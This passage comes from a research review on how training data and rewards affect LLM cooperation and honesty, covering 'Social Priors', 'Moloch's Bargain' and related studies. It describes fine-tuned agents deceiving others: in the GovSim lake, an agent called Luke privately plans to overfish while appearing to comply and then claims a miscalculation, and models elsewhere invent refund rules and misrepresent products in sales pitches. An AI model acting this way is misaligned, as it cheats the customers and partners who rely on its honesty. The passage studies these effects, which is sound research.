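If the affinity effect carries over to real records, it matters who behaves badly in a workplace archive as well as how often. A courteous account manager who quietly misleads clients would influence an assistant more than a hostile one who does the same. A patient adviser who admits mistakes would do more good than an equally honest colleague who barely answers. The courteous deceiver is a particular worry because, when the researchers trained Kimi on pairs of unhelpful characters, the expert-sounding saboteur generally had more influence than the dismissive one, although they ran each configuration only once.

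The type of record could matter too. Customer support tickets and professional advice resemble an assistant's job more than most office chat does, since office chat is usually between peers. Emails also have no narrator describing body language, so the kind of hint that changed Kimi's preferences is more common in novels than in company archives.

This is all extrapolation, because *Story Imprinting* used no real workplace records. Its characters repeat one conspicuous habit across thousands of stories, while real employees are inconsistent and differ from one another. Other text may also dilute the effect. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, but the base model learned much less from the rival characters when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining data.

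The experiments also provide little evidence about whether good characters make an assistant better. GPT-4.1 almost never gave harmful advice before training, so stories about reliable helpers had little room to improve it. The training order also differed from normal practice, because the researchers trained finished assistants on the stories and tested them without any further training. A developer who added an archive to pretraining would then put the model through all of post-training, which might weaken or remove whatever it had learned from the people in the archive.

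## Training on descriptions of how people behave

The helpers in those stories had habits that an assistant could pick up. But in a real corpus, much of the text about conduct, such as audits, news reports and research papers, states how a group of people usually behaves and shows little of the behavior itself.

A model trained on many reports about cheating suppliers might imitate them, or it might only come to expect cheating from others. Either change would make the model less cooperative, so researchers can't tell which one occurred by counting its cooperative choices. The two changes probably need different remedies, since proof that a particular supplier is honest might reassure a model that is suspicious when buying but wouldn't stop a model from cheating when it sells.

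In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether descriptions of people change how a model treats them. They use "social prior" to mean a model's expectations about a user's intentions before it knows anything about that particular user.

### Four accounts of the same users

The descriptions concern people who use AI chatbots. Kumar and colleagues compiled 1,675 combinations of a field, a role and a task from public usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge model checked whether someone could plausibly do each task for any of four motives, and 1,625 combinations passed. In one, a product manager asks an AI assistant to draft a strategy document.

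| Corpus | Main motive of AI users | The product manager's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Helping others by legitimate means | Making the product usable for people with severe motor impairments |
| Self-advancing | Pursuing their own goals within the rules | Getting the plan adopted and advancing a career |
| Task-instrumental | Getting the task done | Finishing a document that the project requires |
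| Antisocial | Gaining advantage through deception, coercion or rule-breaking | Deceiving executives into a bigger budget and leaving engineers with impossible deadlines |

Gemma 4, a Google model, wrote four documents from each plan, one per motive. The plan fixed the scenario, outline, names, length and type of document, which could be anything from a newspaper article to a forum thread. Each document presented its motive as an established finding about users in general and used the person in the scenario as an example. None of the documents gave instructions for deceiving anyone. Each finished corpus had 12,358 training documents, averaging almost 900 words, plus 650 for validation.

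The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict the text of these documents. They trained three copies per corpus with different random seeds, and each copy went through its corpus about three times. They then repeated the main experiments on Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. Both models had already been fully trained as assistants before this fine-tuning.

### Whether the models accepted the descriptions

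A model could learn to recite these findings without relying on them elsewhere, so Kumar and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In 97.8% of their answers to closed questions, the antisocial Qwen models endorsed the claim that users mostly want to exploit others, compared with 6.7% for the original model. When the researchers told the models that their fine-tuning had taught them something false and asked for their real opinion, the models' estimates of users' motives still differed depending on the corpus.

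The researchers also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They found a direction in the original model's activations that separated true from false statements about cities and Spanish translations. A statement's position along that direction is a rough score of how strongly the model represents it as true. In each trained model, claims from its own corpus scored higher than the competing ones, and scored lower when negated. Because the direction was found using statements on unrelated subjects, this is better evidence of a changed belief than the questionnaire alone.

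The change also extended to people in general. On a trust questionnaire with a maximum score of 5, the antisocial models' score for trust in AI users fell from 3.67 to 1.00, and their score for trust in people generally fell from 4.00 to 1.67.

### The trust game

In the trust game, the first player has $10 and sends an amount x to a second player. The experimenter triples it, and the second player returns a share r of the tripled money. The first player ends up with:

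10 − x + 3rx = 10 + (3r − 1)x

The first player gains by sending money only if r is more than one third. For example, if the first player sends $4, the second receives $12. The first player ends up with $11 if the second returns $5, but only $9 if the second returns $3.

Expectations can therefore change the best choice even when the player's goal stays the same. A player who cares only about the average payoff should send all $10 if the expected share is 38%, and nothing if it is 32%.

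Kumar and colleagues always gave the model the first player's role. They asked how much it would send and, in a separate conversation, how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. The table shows the average answers when the model had no information about the other player's past behavior.

| Other player | Expected return, original model | Expected return, antisocial models | Amount sent, original model | Amount sent, antisocial models |
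|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $11.30 | $9.73 | $1.54 | $3.47 |
| AI-assistant user | $10.60 | $7.04 | $0.42 | $3.01 |
| AI agent | $14.48 | $8.83 | $1.04 | $5.29 |

Dividing the expected returns by $30 gives the expected share. For the original model, the shares are 38%, 35% and 48%, so sending would pay in all three cases. For the antisocial models, they are 32%, 23% and 29%, so it would never pay.

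The amounts sent don't follow this pattern. The antisocial models sent more than the original model in every row, even though they expected less back. The prosocial models also sent more than the original, so something about training on the documents seems to have increased transfers regardless of what the documents claimed.

Comparing the prosocial and antisocial models avoids much of this problem. The prosocial models predicted higher returns than the antisocial models did from all three kinds of player, with the largest gap for AI-assistant users. They also sent more to people and AI-assistant users. In a later analysis that pooled 72 trust-game prompts, the prosocial models sent an average of $5.78, compared with $4.01 for the antisocial models.

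### The same record from a person and a random device

In other versions, the prompt listed ten past exchanges in which the other player had been either generous or exploitative. Sometimes a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The table shows how much of the $10 the models sent.

| Who decided the return | Record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
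| Person | Generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person | Exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device | Generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

Favorable expectations about people aren't always better. The antisocial models were sensible to distrust an exploitative person, because someone who has returned very little in ten exchanges will probably do so again. The prosocial models were likely to lose money on the $4.3 they sent. Oddly, they sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges, so seven more made them more generous.

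The antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 when a random device had the same record. The original model sent nearly the same amount in both cases. With the device, the rest of the tripled money still went to the other participant, so a general reluctance to part with money or to benefit others can't explain why the antisocial models sent so little to a person. They seem to have sent less because a person controlled the return.

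Expected returns don't fully explain the contrast either, because the device's record was just as poor. The models may have treated bad returns from a random device as bad luck and bad returns from a person as a sign of character. People sometimes make a related distinction, which researchers call betrayal aversion. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of experiments with people, describes a study by Aimone and colleagues in which participants took the risk 63% of the time with a computer and 49% of the time with a person, even though another person received the second player's payoff in both cases. The review also cites contrary evidence. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, 44.6% of participants wanted better odds to trust a person than to take a similar gamble, but 32.1% accepted worse odds.

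The results for AI-assistant users are harder to explain by expected returns alone. After a generous record, both the prosocial and the antisocial models predicted about $15 back from $10, enough to make sending everything worthwhile. Yet the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the prosocial ones. Either the forecasts, which were chosen from five ranges, missed a difference in expectations, or the antisocial models were less willing to deal with these users for some other reason.

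### Suspicion in ordinary conversation

The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Kumar and colleagues then added five earlier requests from the same fictional user. For ambiguous requests, the other trained models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to infer bad intent after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. The antisocial models' judgments were the same after either history, even though evidence of good behavior had raised their transfers in the trust game.

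In one conversation, a user asked whether it would be wrong not to help a husband negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described the user as someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while an antisocial model described someone using the negotiation for "emotional leverage". Words connected with manipulation, deception, coercion or advantage appeared in 36% of the antisocial models' descriptions of users, and in at most 8% of the other models'.

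A judge model also rated the antisocial models as less sycophantic than the others. They may have been less likely to validate what users said because they treated users with suspicion. Lower sycophancy alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model had become more trustworthy.

### A shared lake

Cooperation often involves more than two parties, so the researchers also used a fishing simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit:

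next month's stock = min(100, 2 × (stock − total catch))

The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. An agent that takes more than 10 tons benefits immediately but leaves less for everyone later.

After the document training, the models sometimes wrote article-like text or gave answers that the simulation couldn't parse. The researchers therefore gave every Qwen model, including the original, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks using software tools. This reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The simulation then ran for up to 12 months.

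| Group | Groups reaching month 12 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Four original agents and one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original agents and one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

One antisocial agent was enough to make every group fail. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. But training on descriptions of helpful users didn't improve on the original model, which already sustained the lake every time. Groups of five prosocial agents did considerably worse than groups of five original ones, so training on favorable descriptions may also have damaged something cooperation requires.

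In one run that ended in collapse, Luke, the antisocial agent, took 25 tons in the first month and the others took 10 each, which left 35 tons to grow to 70. When the others complained, Luke proposed a limit of 15 tons each, and they agreed. In private notes for the second month, Luke planned to take 25 tons while appearing to comply. The others took 46 tons between them, and Luke emptied the lake by taking the remaining 24. Luke then told the group that the catch had been a miscalculation.

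The original agents contributed to this collapse. A lake with 70 tons can replace a total catch of only 35, so they overfished even not counting Luke's share. Cooperation failed partly because they accepted a harmful proposal from an agent that had just taken more than its share.

In all 15 runs, the antisocial agent's first private notes included a plan to mislead the others. In 32 of the 39 cases that the researchers could check, the agent next requested a larger catch than it had promised. Two Claude models labeled the notes and conversations without seeing which corpus each agent had been trained on, and humans reviewed the labels.

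### How much text it took

Training only on uniform claims about exploiters is unrealistic, so Kumar and colleagues mixed antisocial documents into ordinary web text while keeping the total amount of training fixed. When antisocial documents made up 1% of training tokens, the models endorsed the antisocial claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. That 1% consisted of only about 130 different documents, each used roughly three times.

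The effect on behavior is less clear. The models sent an unfamiliar person $4.38 at the 1% dose and $3.51 when all the documents were antisocial. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the 1% dose changed the models' stated beliefs than that it changed their behavior. The 1% is also a share of a short fine-tuning run on a finished model. In pretraining, 1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be about 59 billion tokens, spread through a much longer process and followed by post-training.

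### Text about AI, bad news and changes of persona

The antisocial documents sometimes described AI assistants as tools for exploitation, so the models might have learned about assistants instead of people. To test this, the researchers generated a second antisocial corpus under rules that discouraged describing how assistants behave. Models trained on it endorsed the antisocial claims just as strongly, and no lake survived when one of them was present. A few sentences about assistants still got through the filter, so this control reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

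Some decisions also changed considerably. After a generous record, the new models sent an AI-assistant user $7.25, about twice as much as the first antisocial models did. The findings about the belief and the collapse of the lake are therefore more robust than the exact amounts sent in the trust game.

By contrast, models trained on documents about misaligned AI endorsed the antisocial claims about users only 7.8% of the time, and 5 of 15 lakes with one such agent survived. None of these agents' private notes contained a plan to mislead.

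Another possible cause was the gloomy tone of the antisocial documents. To test this, the researchers trained models on stories of good or bad luck that no person had caused, such as a late frost that ruins an orchard. The bad-luck model sent less money than the original model but expected about the same return, and both luck models attributed bad intentions to users less often than the antisocial models did. Gloomy text therefore doesn't reproduce the suspicion. The lake experiment gave no meaningful results for these models because they often answered with stories or bare numbers, so tone may still have contributed to the overfishing.

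The document training also moved the models away from their usual assistant persona, and the antisocial models moved furthest. Kumar and colleagues measured this along the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations that separates its default persona from other roles. When they limited movement along this axis, average transfers fell from $5.78 to $5.55 in the prosocial models and from $4.01 to $3.29 in the antisocial ones. Because the gap between the two groups grew, movement along the axis can't explain the gap.

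The antisocial models' activations had also shifted toward roles such as saboteur, spy and hacker. Pushing activations along a combined persona direction changed transfers by at most $0.09, and adjusting emotion-related activations within roughly the natural range changed transfers by at most $0.13. These tests covered stated beliefs and trust-game choices but not the lake, so a change of persona could still have caused the deception there.

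### Results from Olmo

Olmo's stated beliefs changed just as strongly. In two closed question formats, each of the trained models' 240 answers matched the corpus that model was trained on. The original model sent an unfamiliar person $2.3, the prosocial models sent $3.4, and the antisocial models sent $1.1. Antisocial training therefore reduced transfers in Olmo, which it did not do in Qwen.

However, the antisocial Olmo models expected slightly more back than the prosocial ones ($13.2 versus $12.6). Lower expected returns therefore can't explain why the antisocial models sent less, unless the forecast question failed to measure the expectations they used when choosing. This is the most serious problem for the expectation account in the study.

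The device result only partly held in Olmo. The antisocial models did distinguish between devices and people, sending $3.5 to a device with an exploitative record and $1.5 to a person with one. But the prosocial models sent the device $6.5, more than the antisocial models did, which is the reverse of the order in Qwen.

The lake collapsed in every group with one antisocial Olmo agent, but survived in 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent. It also collapsed in all 15 groups made up entirely of prosocial agents. The original Olmo model sustained the lake in only three of five runs, so it was a less stable baseline than Qwen.

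### Expectation and imitation

The expectation account has a well-known parallel in human behavior. Many people are conditional cooperators, whom *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* describes as contributing more when they expect more from others. In the experiments in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, each extra unit people expected others to contribute was associated with 0.63 to 1.03 extra units in their own contributions. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since generous people may assume that others are like them.

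Expectations also help predict what existing models do. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy various models expect a trust-game partner to be. These estimates predicted the models' decisions better than human expectations or the assumption that all levels of trustworthiness are equally likely. *Social Priors* adds an intervention by changing descriptions of people and observing how behavior toward them changes.

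This could make a model less cooperative even if it never copies an exploiter. In the trust game, it can be sensible for a player who expects a smaller share back to keep the money. At the lake, an agent that expects the others to take everything gains little by leaving fish for next month. In his first private notes, Luke gave the others' likely deception as a reason for taking more.

Those notes also included the goal of dominating the others by making them worse off, which goes beyond self-protection. In the second month, Luke's notes still described the group as a contest in deception, although all four of the others had just taken their fair share. A purely defensive agent should have revised its view of the group after seeing this, and would have had no need to invent an excuse.

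The questionnaire results also suggest imitation. The "dark triad" personality traits are Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. Kumar and colleagues gave the models 1,000 situations per trait and measured how often they chose a response that fit that trait.

| Trait | Original | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 22% | 96% |
| Narcissism | 12% | 86% |
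| Psychopathy | 2% | 96% |

A model might choose some of these responses because it now expects people to behave that way, so the scores don't measure imitation alone. The open-ended answers are harder to explain this way. A judge's average alignment rating for them fell from 84 to 23 out of 100, although each model answered only eight questions.

The antisocial models also helped more with malicious requests. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for direct help, they scored 0.27 and the original model scored 0.03. On harmless requests, they were slightly less helpful than the original. Their greater willingness to help with malicious requests suggests that they learned some tolerance for exploitation or lost some of their safety training, since suspicion should have made them more careful with people who had bad intentions.

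The antisocial models gave money away even when they could not be repaid, which complicates the imitation account because a straightforward copy of an exploiter would have kept the money. In a dictator game where the experimenter tripled the gift, the original model gave a person nothing. The antisocial models gave $3.02, with large differences between training runs, and models trained on the second antisocial corpus gave $9.39.

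The best evidence that the models' expectations changed is the contrast between the person and the random device, together with the suspicion of harmless requests. The planned deception and the help with malicious requests are better evidence that the models also adopted some bad conduct. Both effects probably occurred, but the experiments can't show how much each contributed to the loss of cooperation. The two are hard to separate because each document described an exploiter's aims and also made a claim about users in general.

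The researchers tested only the first player's decision. Testing the models as the second player would help distinguish distrust from imitation. In a trust game played once, the second player already has the money and has nothing to fear from the first. If antisocial training made a model return less, imitation would be a better explanation than distrust.

The expectation effect means that even honest reports of dishonesty in real training data could make a model too suspicious. Thousands of court opinions that condemn fraud, for example, might still teach it to expect fraud from ordinary customers. Removing every report of fraud could instead leave a model that works as a purchasing agent too willing to pay in advance. Data that accurately represents how often people cheat would probably be better for the model than data that always flatters them.

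Post-training may also change these expectations. In an exploratory comparison of Olmo checkpoints, outputs from the pretrained version, with some added conversation training, mostly attributed AI use to getting tasks done, while those from the finished assistant mostly attributed it to legitimate self-advancement. Kumar and colleagues added their documents only after post-training, so they didn't test whether a social prior learned in pretraining would survive it.

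## Training on commercial choices and rewards

The documents in that experiment described exploitative people but didn't give the model a task. A company that wants a sales or purchasing agent would usually train for the job more directly. It can fine-tune a model on examples of the choices it wants, or let the model act and reward the results.

Training on examples gives the model conduct to reproduce. Training with rewards can favor dishonest sales pitches even if nobody has written one for the model to copy, but the model has to produce such pitches at least occasionally for the reward to strengthen them.

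### Examples computed from economic theory

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) took their examples from theory instead of human records. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose like *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who cares only about their own payoff. They fine-tuned another to choose like *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

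All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. A strategy x specifies what a player does when moving first, after seeing cooperation and after seeing defection. Each type picks the strategy with the highest utility u:

u(economicus) = Σ_ζ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ)

u(moralis) = (1 − κ) · Σ_ζ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ · Σ_ζ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ)

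Here ζ is one way the game could go, π(ζ) is the player's own payoff in that case, and η is the probability of ζ. The symbol ŷ stands for the player's beliefs about the opponent. In the last sum, x replaces ŷ because the player imagines an opponent who uses the same strategy. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives self-interest and the moral term equal weight. They took the beliefs from an experiment with people, in which 33% cooperated when moving first, 28% cooperated after the other player cooperated, and 11% cooperated after a defection.

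One of their sample games pays 81 points each for mutual cooperation and 38 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. The formulas give these utilities, assuming that a player is equally likely to move first or second:

| Strategy | Expected points (*economicus*) | Points if both play this way | Average of the two (*moralis*) |
|---|---|---|---|
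| Always defect | 49.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate when first, always defect when second | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, return cooperation when second | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

*Homo economicus* therefore exploits a cooperative opponent, while *homo moralis* gives up about 1.5 expected points to cooperate in return. Lu and colleagues generated 400 games with different payoffs for each type. Every training example contained the game, the calculation and the resulting choice. In most of the games, an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would have chosen differently.

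### Whether the preferences carried over

Lu and colleagues then tested both copies on this game and on trust and ultimatum games that they hadn't trained on.

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | *Economicus* copy | *Moralis* copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
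| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the training game, the copies mostly followed the theory when they moved second. For example, the *moralis* copy returned cooperation only 32% of the time in the one game where mutual cooperation paid 45 points and the two payoffs for one-sided defection averaged 50. In that game, both players would do better on average if whoever moved second always defected. When moving first, however, the *economicus* copy always cooperated, even though its own beliefs about the opponent made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that it did so because the training data contained many games in which cooperating first was the best move. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated at high rates whichever of the two sets of preferences the prompt described.

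The copies' behavior in the other games fits the theory less well. A selfish player should never return money in this trust game, but the *economicus* copy did so more than half the time. A selfish player should also accept any split that pays more than refusing, but the copy refused 44% of such splits. Lu and colleagues explain that *homo moralis* should propose unequal splits and accept any offer, since each player is equally likely to be on either side. The *moralis* copy never proposed an unequal split and refused half of the offers. Fine-tuning therefore changed behavior in the new games without transferring the preferences.

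The moral dilemmas concerned self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three models always judged that the car should save the larger number. Lu and colleagues also asked how willing each model would be, on a scale of 0 to 100, to buy a car programmed that way. The *economicus* copy answered 88 on average when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The *moralis* copy answered 67 and 66, close to the original GPT-4o's 71 and 66, so its training had little visible effect on these answers. The *economicus* copy also expressed no interest in buying a car that protects its passengers, which is odd for a supposedly selfish model.

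In the pricing test, two copies ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, and firm i sold this many units at price pᵢ:

qᵢ = 100 · e^(8 − 4pᵢ) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

If each firm sets its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all the models charged more than 1.47, with the original GPT-4o charging the most and the *moralis* copy the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the *economicus* copy's prices scattered around 1.47, and the *moralis* copy often charged slightly less.

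A *homo moralis* seller asks what would happen if both firms priced the same way, so it should charge more than 1.47. By the demand formula, each firm earns about 22 per round if both charge 1.47 and about 34 if both charge 1.93. Lower prices help customers, but the utility function doesn't include them. The *moralis* copy may have learned a looser idea of fairness, or its low prices may be due to chance, since Lu and colleagues ran each pairing only three times per prompt.

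### Wrong professional advice and dishonesty

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed answers in programming, mathematics, medicine, finance and law, rather than on game choices, and then tested whether the models lied about other things. They wanted to know whether the broadly malicious behavior that training on insecure code can cause includes dishonesty.

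The training answers were synthetic, and each field had a correct, a subtly flawed and a severely flawed set. In the main test, the MASK benchmark, a model first answers a factual question asked neutrally, which is meant to show what it believes. It is then questioned in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. In one example, the model works for a seller whose product contains harmful substances, and a customer asks whether the product is healthy. A judge model checks whether the answer contradicts the belief. The table shows scores on the part of the test about stating facts, where higher scores mean more honesty.

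| Fine-tuning answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 58.8 | 32.1 |
| Finance, correct | 49.3 | 64.2 | 39.1 |
| Finance, subtly flawed | 21.2 | 24.1 | 20.8 |
| Finance, severely flawed | 15.0 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Law, correct | 52.6 | 65.7 | 39.1 |
| Law, subtly flawed | 20.1 | 26.6 | 8.4 |
| Law, severely flawed | 11.7 | 16.8 | 9.5 |

These drops are large in all three models. Training on flawed medical or mathematical answers had smaller effects on Llama. Its score was 55.1 after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on flawed ones. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3.

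Some results went the other way. Qwen2.5 scored 43.1 after training on sound code and 53.3 after training on insecure code. On the part of MASK about spreading disinformation, the same model scored 85.6 after training on correct medical answers and 98.4 after training on severely flawed ones. It had scored only 44.1 before fine-tuning, so both kinds of medical training raised this score a great deal. This suggests the score depends on the style of the answers as well as on honesty.

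What the model learned from the flawed answers is also debatable. An adviser who recommends a bad investment may be lying, careless or ignorant, and the training answers don't show which. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might contradict its earlier statement for that reason alone. The neutral question is meant to rule this out, but it works only if the model answers it as well as it can.

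### How much flawed advice it takes

In practice, a few bad answers are more likely to slip into a mostly good dataset. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed flawed medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, in proportions from 1% to 50%. They also measured a deception rate on a second benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

| Share of flawed answers | Llama honesty score | Llama deception rate | Qwen2.5 deception rate |
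|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% | 62.8 | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 1% | 50.4 | – | – |
| 2% | 43.1 | – | 22.8% |
| 5% | 44.2 | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 39.4 | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 33.9 | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 35.8 | 30.6% | – |
| 50% | – | 26.7% | – |

The paper's main claim is that training on data that is 1% flawed lowers honesty by more than 20%. With 1% flawed answers (about 100 examples), Llama scored a fifth lower than after training on ordinary instruction data alone, but slightly higher than before any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 scored about a quarter lower even than before fine-tuning.

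The deception rates are less consistent. Llama's rate shows no trend at doses up to 20%, and it is lower at 50% than at 30%. When Hu and colleagues used a different set of instruction examples, Qwen2.5's rate stayed between 19% and 25% at every dose, compared with 25% for the ordinary data alone. The evidence that small amounts of bad advice make a model contradict its beliefs under pressure is therefore weak on this test, though fairly good on the other.

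Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is halfway between training on examples and training on rewards. Llama played a therapist to simulated users, such as an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wanted to start drinking again. Some users were biased toward answers that indulged them. The users rated the conversations, and Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 with the highest ratings. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were. The benchmark has only about 180 questions, so the increase with 10% biased users amounts to roughly five answers, but the increases at higher shares are more convincing.

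### Sales pitches chosen by simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied the same kind of selection to selling. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches based on descriptions of electronics from Amazon. For each product, GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personas, each of whom compared two pitches and chose one. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product description.

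In the simpler training method, called rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred. If a is the product description, m_y the winning pitch and π the model's probability of writing it, training minimises:

L = −E[log π(m_y | a)]

The alternative, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. Both methods are imitation in the mathematical sense, but the model imitates whichever of its own pitches the customers preferred.

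El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product, and human raters checked a sample of its judgments.

| Model | Contests won against the original | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, original | – | 0.91% |
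| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In a typical example, the original model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Both numbers come from Llama, but from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, the model's share of wins was 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. With text feedback, the share of wins was 5.9 points above 50%, and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

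The increase is small partly because the model rarely misled customers to begin with. As an illustration, suppose that misleading pitches win 57% of their contests against honest ones, and that the model learns to produce them as often as they appear among the winners. With a starting rate d of 2.28%, the new rate would be:

d² + 2d(1 − d) × 0.57 ≈ 2.6%

That matches the rate after text feedback. Ten rounds of the same selection would raise it to about 8%. El and Zou didn't report how often misleading pitches won, so 57% is only a guess. But the calculation shows how a weak customer preference could add up if a company kept retraining its sales agent on the pitches that sold.

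Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, yet it hardly sold more, which complicates the idea that greater success comes with more deception. Fine-tuning might have made it less accurate for reasons unrelated to customers' preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help settle this.

El and Zou also trained models to win votes and to attract engagement on social media. Across the three settings, they tested both models for five kinds of harmful content, which increased after training in nine of the ten cases. The effects varied a lot by model. On social media, text feedback raised Qwen's disinformation from 1.66% of posts to 4.79% but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%.

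The sales gain carried over to human participants, who preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback to the original model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

### Rewards for the company and for the customer

False claims in a sales pitch could be mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that makes that explanation less likely. A model works in customer service and talks to a simulated customer who is entitled to something, such as a refund to a credit card. Before the conversation, the model has to show that it knows about the entitlement. It then gets a private instruction to avoid paying the refund, which doesn't mention lying.

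Without any extra training, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied in this situation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in slightly more than half of the conversations. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers used for most of their training experiments, lied about as often as DeepSeek.

Llama handled cases from all eight areas of customer service in the benchmark, and was rewarded for either the outcome the company wanted or the one the customer was entitled to. In separate experiments, the reward depended on whether a judge model had found a lie. Llama was trained in three ways: fine-tuning on the best-scoring conversations, training on pairs of better and worse ones, and reinforcement learning during new conversations. The table shows the change in the rate of lying on new cases, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

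| Reward and method | Trained toward business | Trained toward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, best conversations | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Outcome, pairs | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Outcome, reinforcement learning | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| Judge's lie label, best conversations | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| Judge's lie label, pairs | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |

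The only change whose interval excludes zero came from fine-tuning on conversations in which the customer got what they were entitled to, which reduced lying from 51% to 40%. In one case, the original Llama invented a rule about store credit to avoid a card refund, while the trained version issued the refund. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, lied 21% of the time before training. Its lying rate changed by +2 (−15 to +18) and +3 (−15 to +23) after business training, and by −3 (−19 to +14) and −4 (−20 to +12) after honesty training.

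With 14 intervals in total, we would expect about 0.7 to exclude zero by chance even if none of the training had any effect, so the single clear result needs a replication. Every estimate for honesty training is negative, which is reassuring, although several are too close to zero to mean much.

The lack of a clear effect from business training doesn't show that it is safe. The original Llama reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of conversations and the customer's in 49%, so business training had far fewer successes to learn from. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 50 steps. The two studies are compatible, because the intervals are wide enough to include an effect many times larger than the one in *Moloch's Bargain*, where misrepresentation rose by at most about half a percentage point.

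Training may also have made the lies succeed more often. After fine-tuning on conversations selected by the judge's lie label, Llama's lies in conversations without a business incentive succeeded about 76% of the time, up from 41%. A lie usually counted as successful if the customer didn't notice it and didn't get what they were entitled to. The increase was about the same whether the researchers had selected for lies or for honesty, so the choice between them can't explain it. The intervals for the increase are also very wide, from 11 to about 62 percentage points.

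### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

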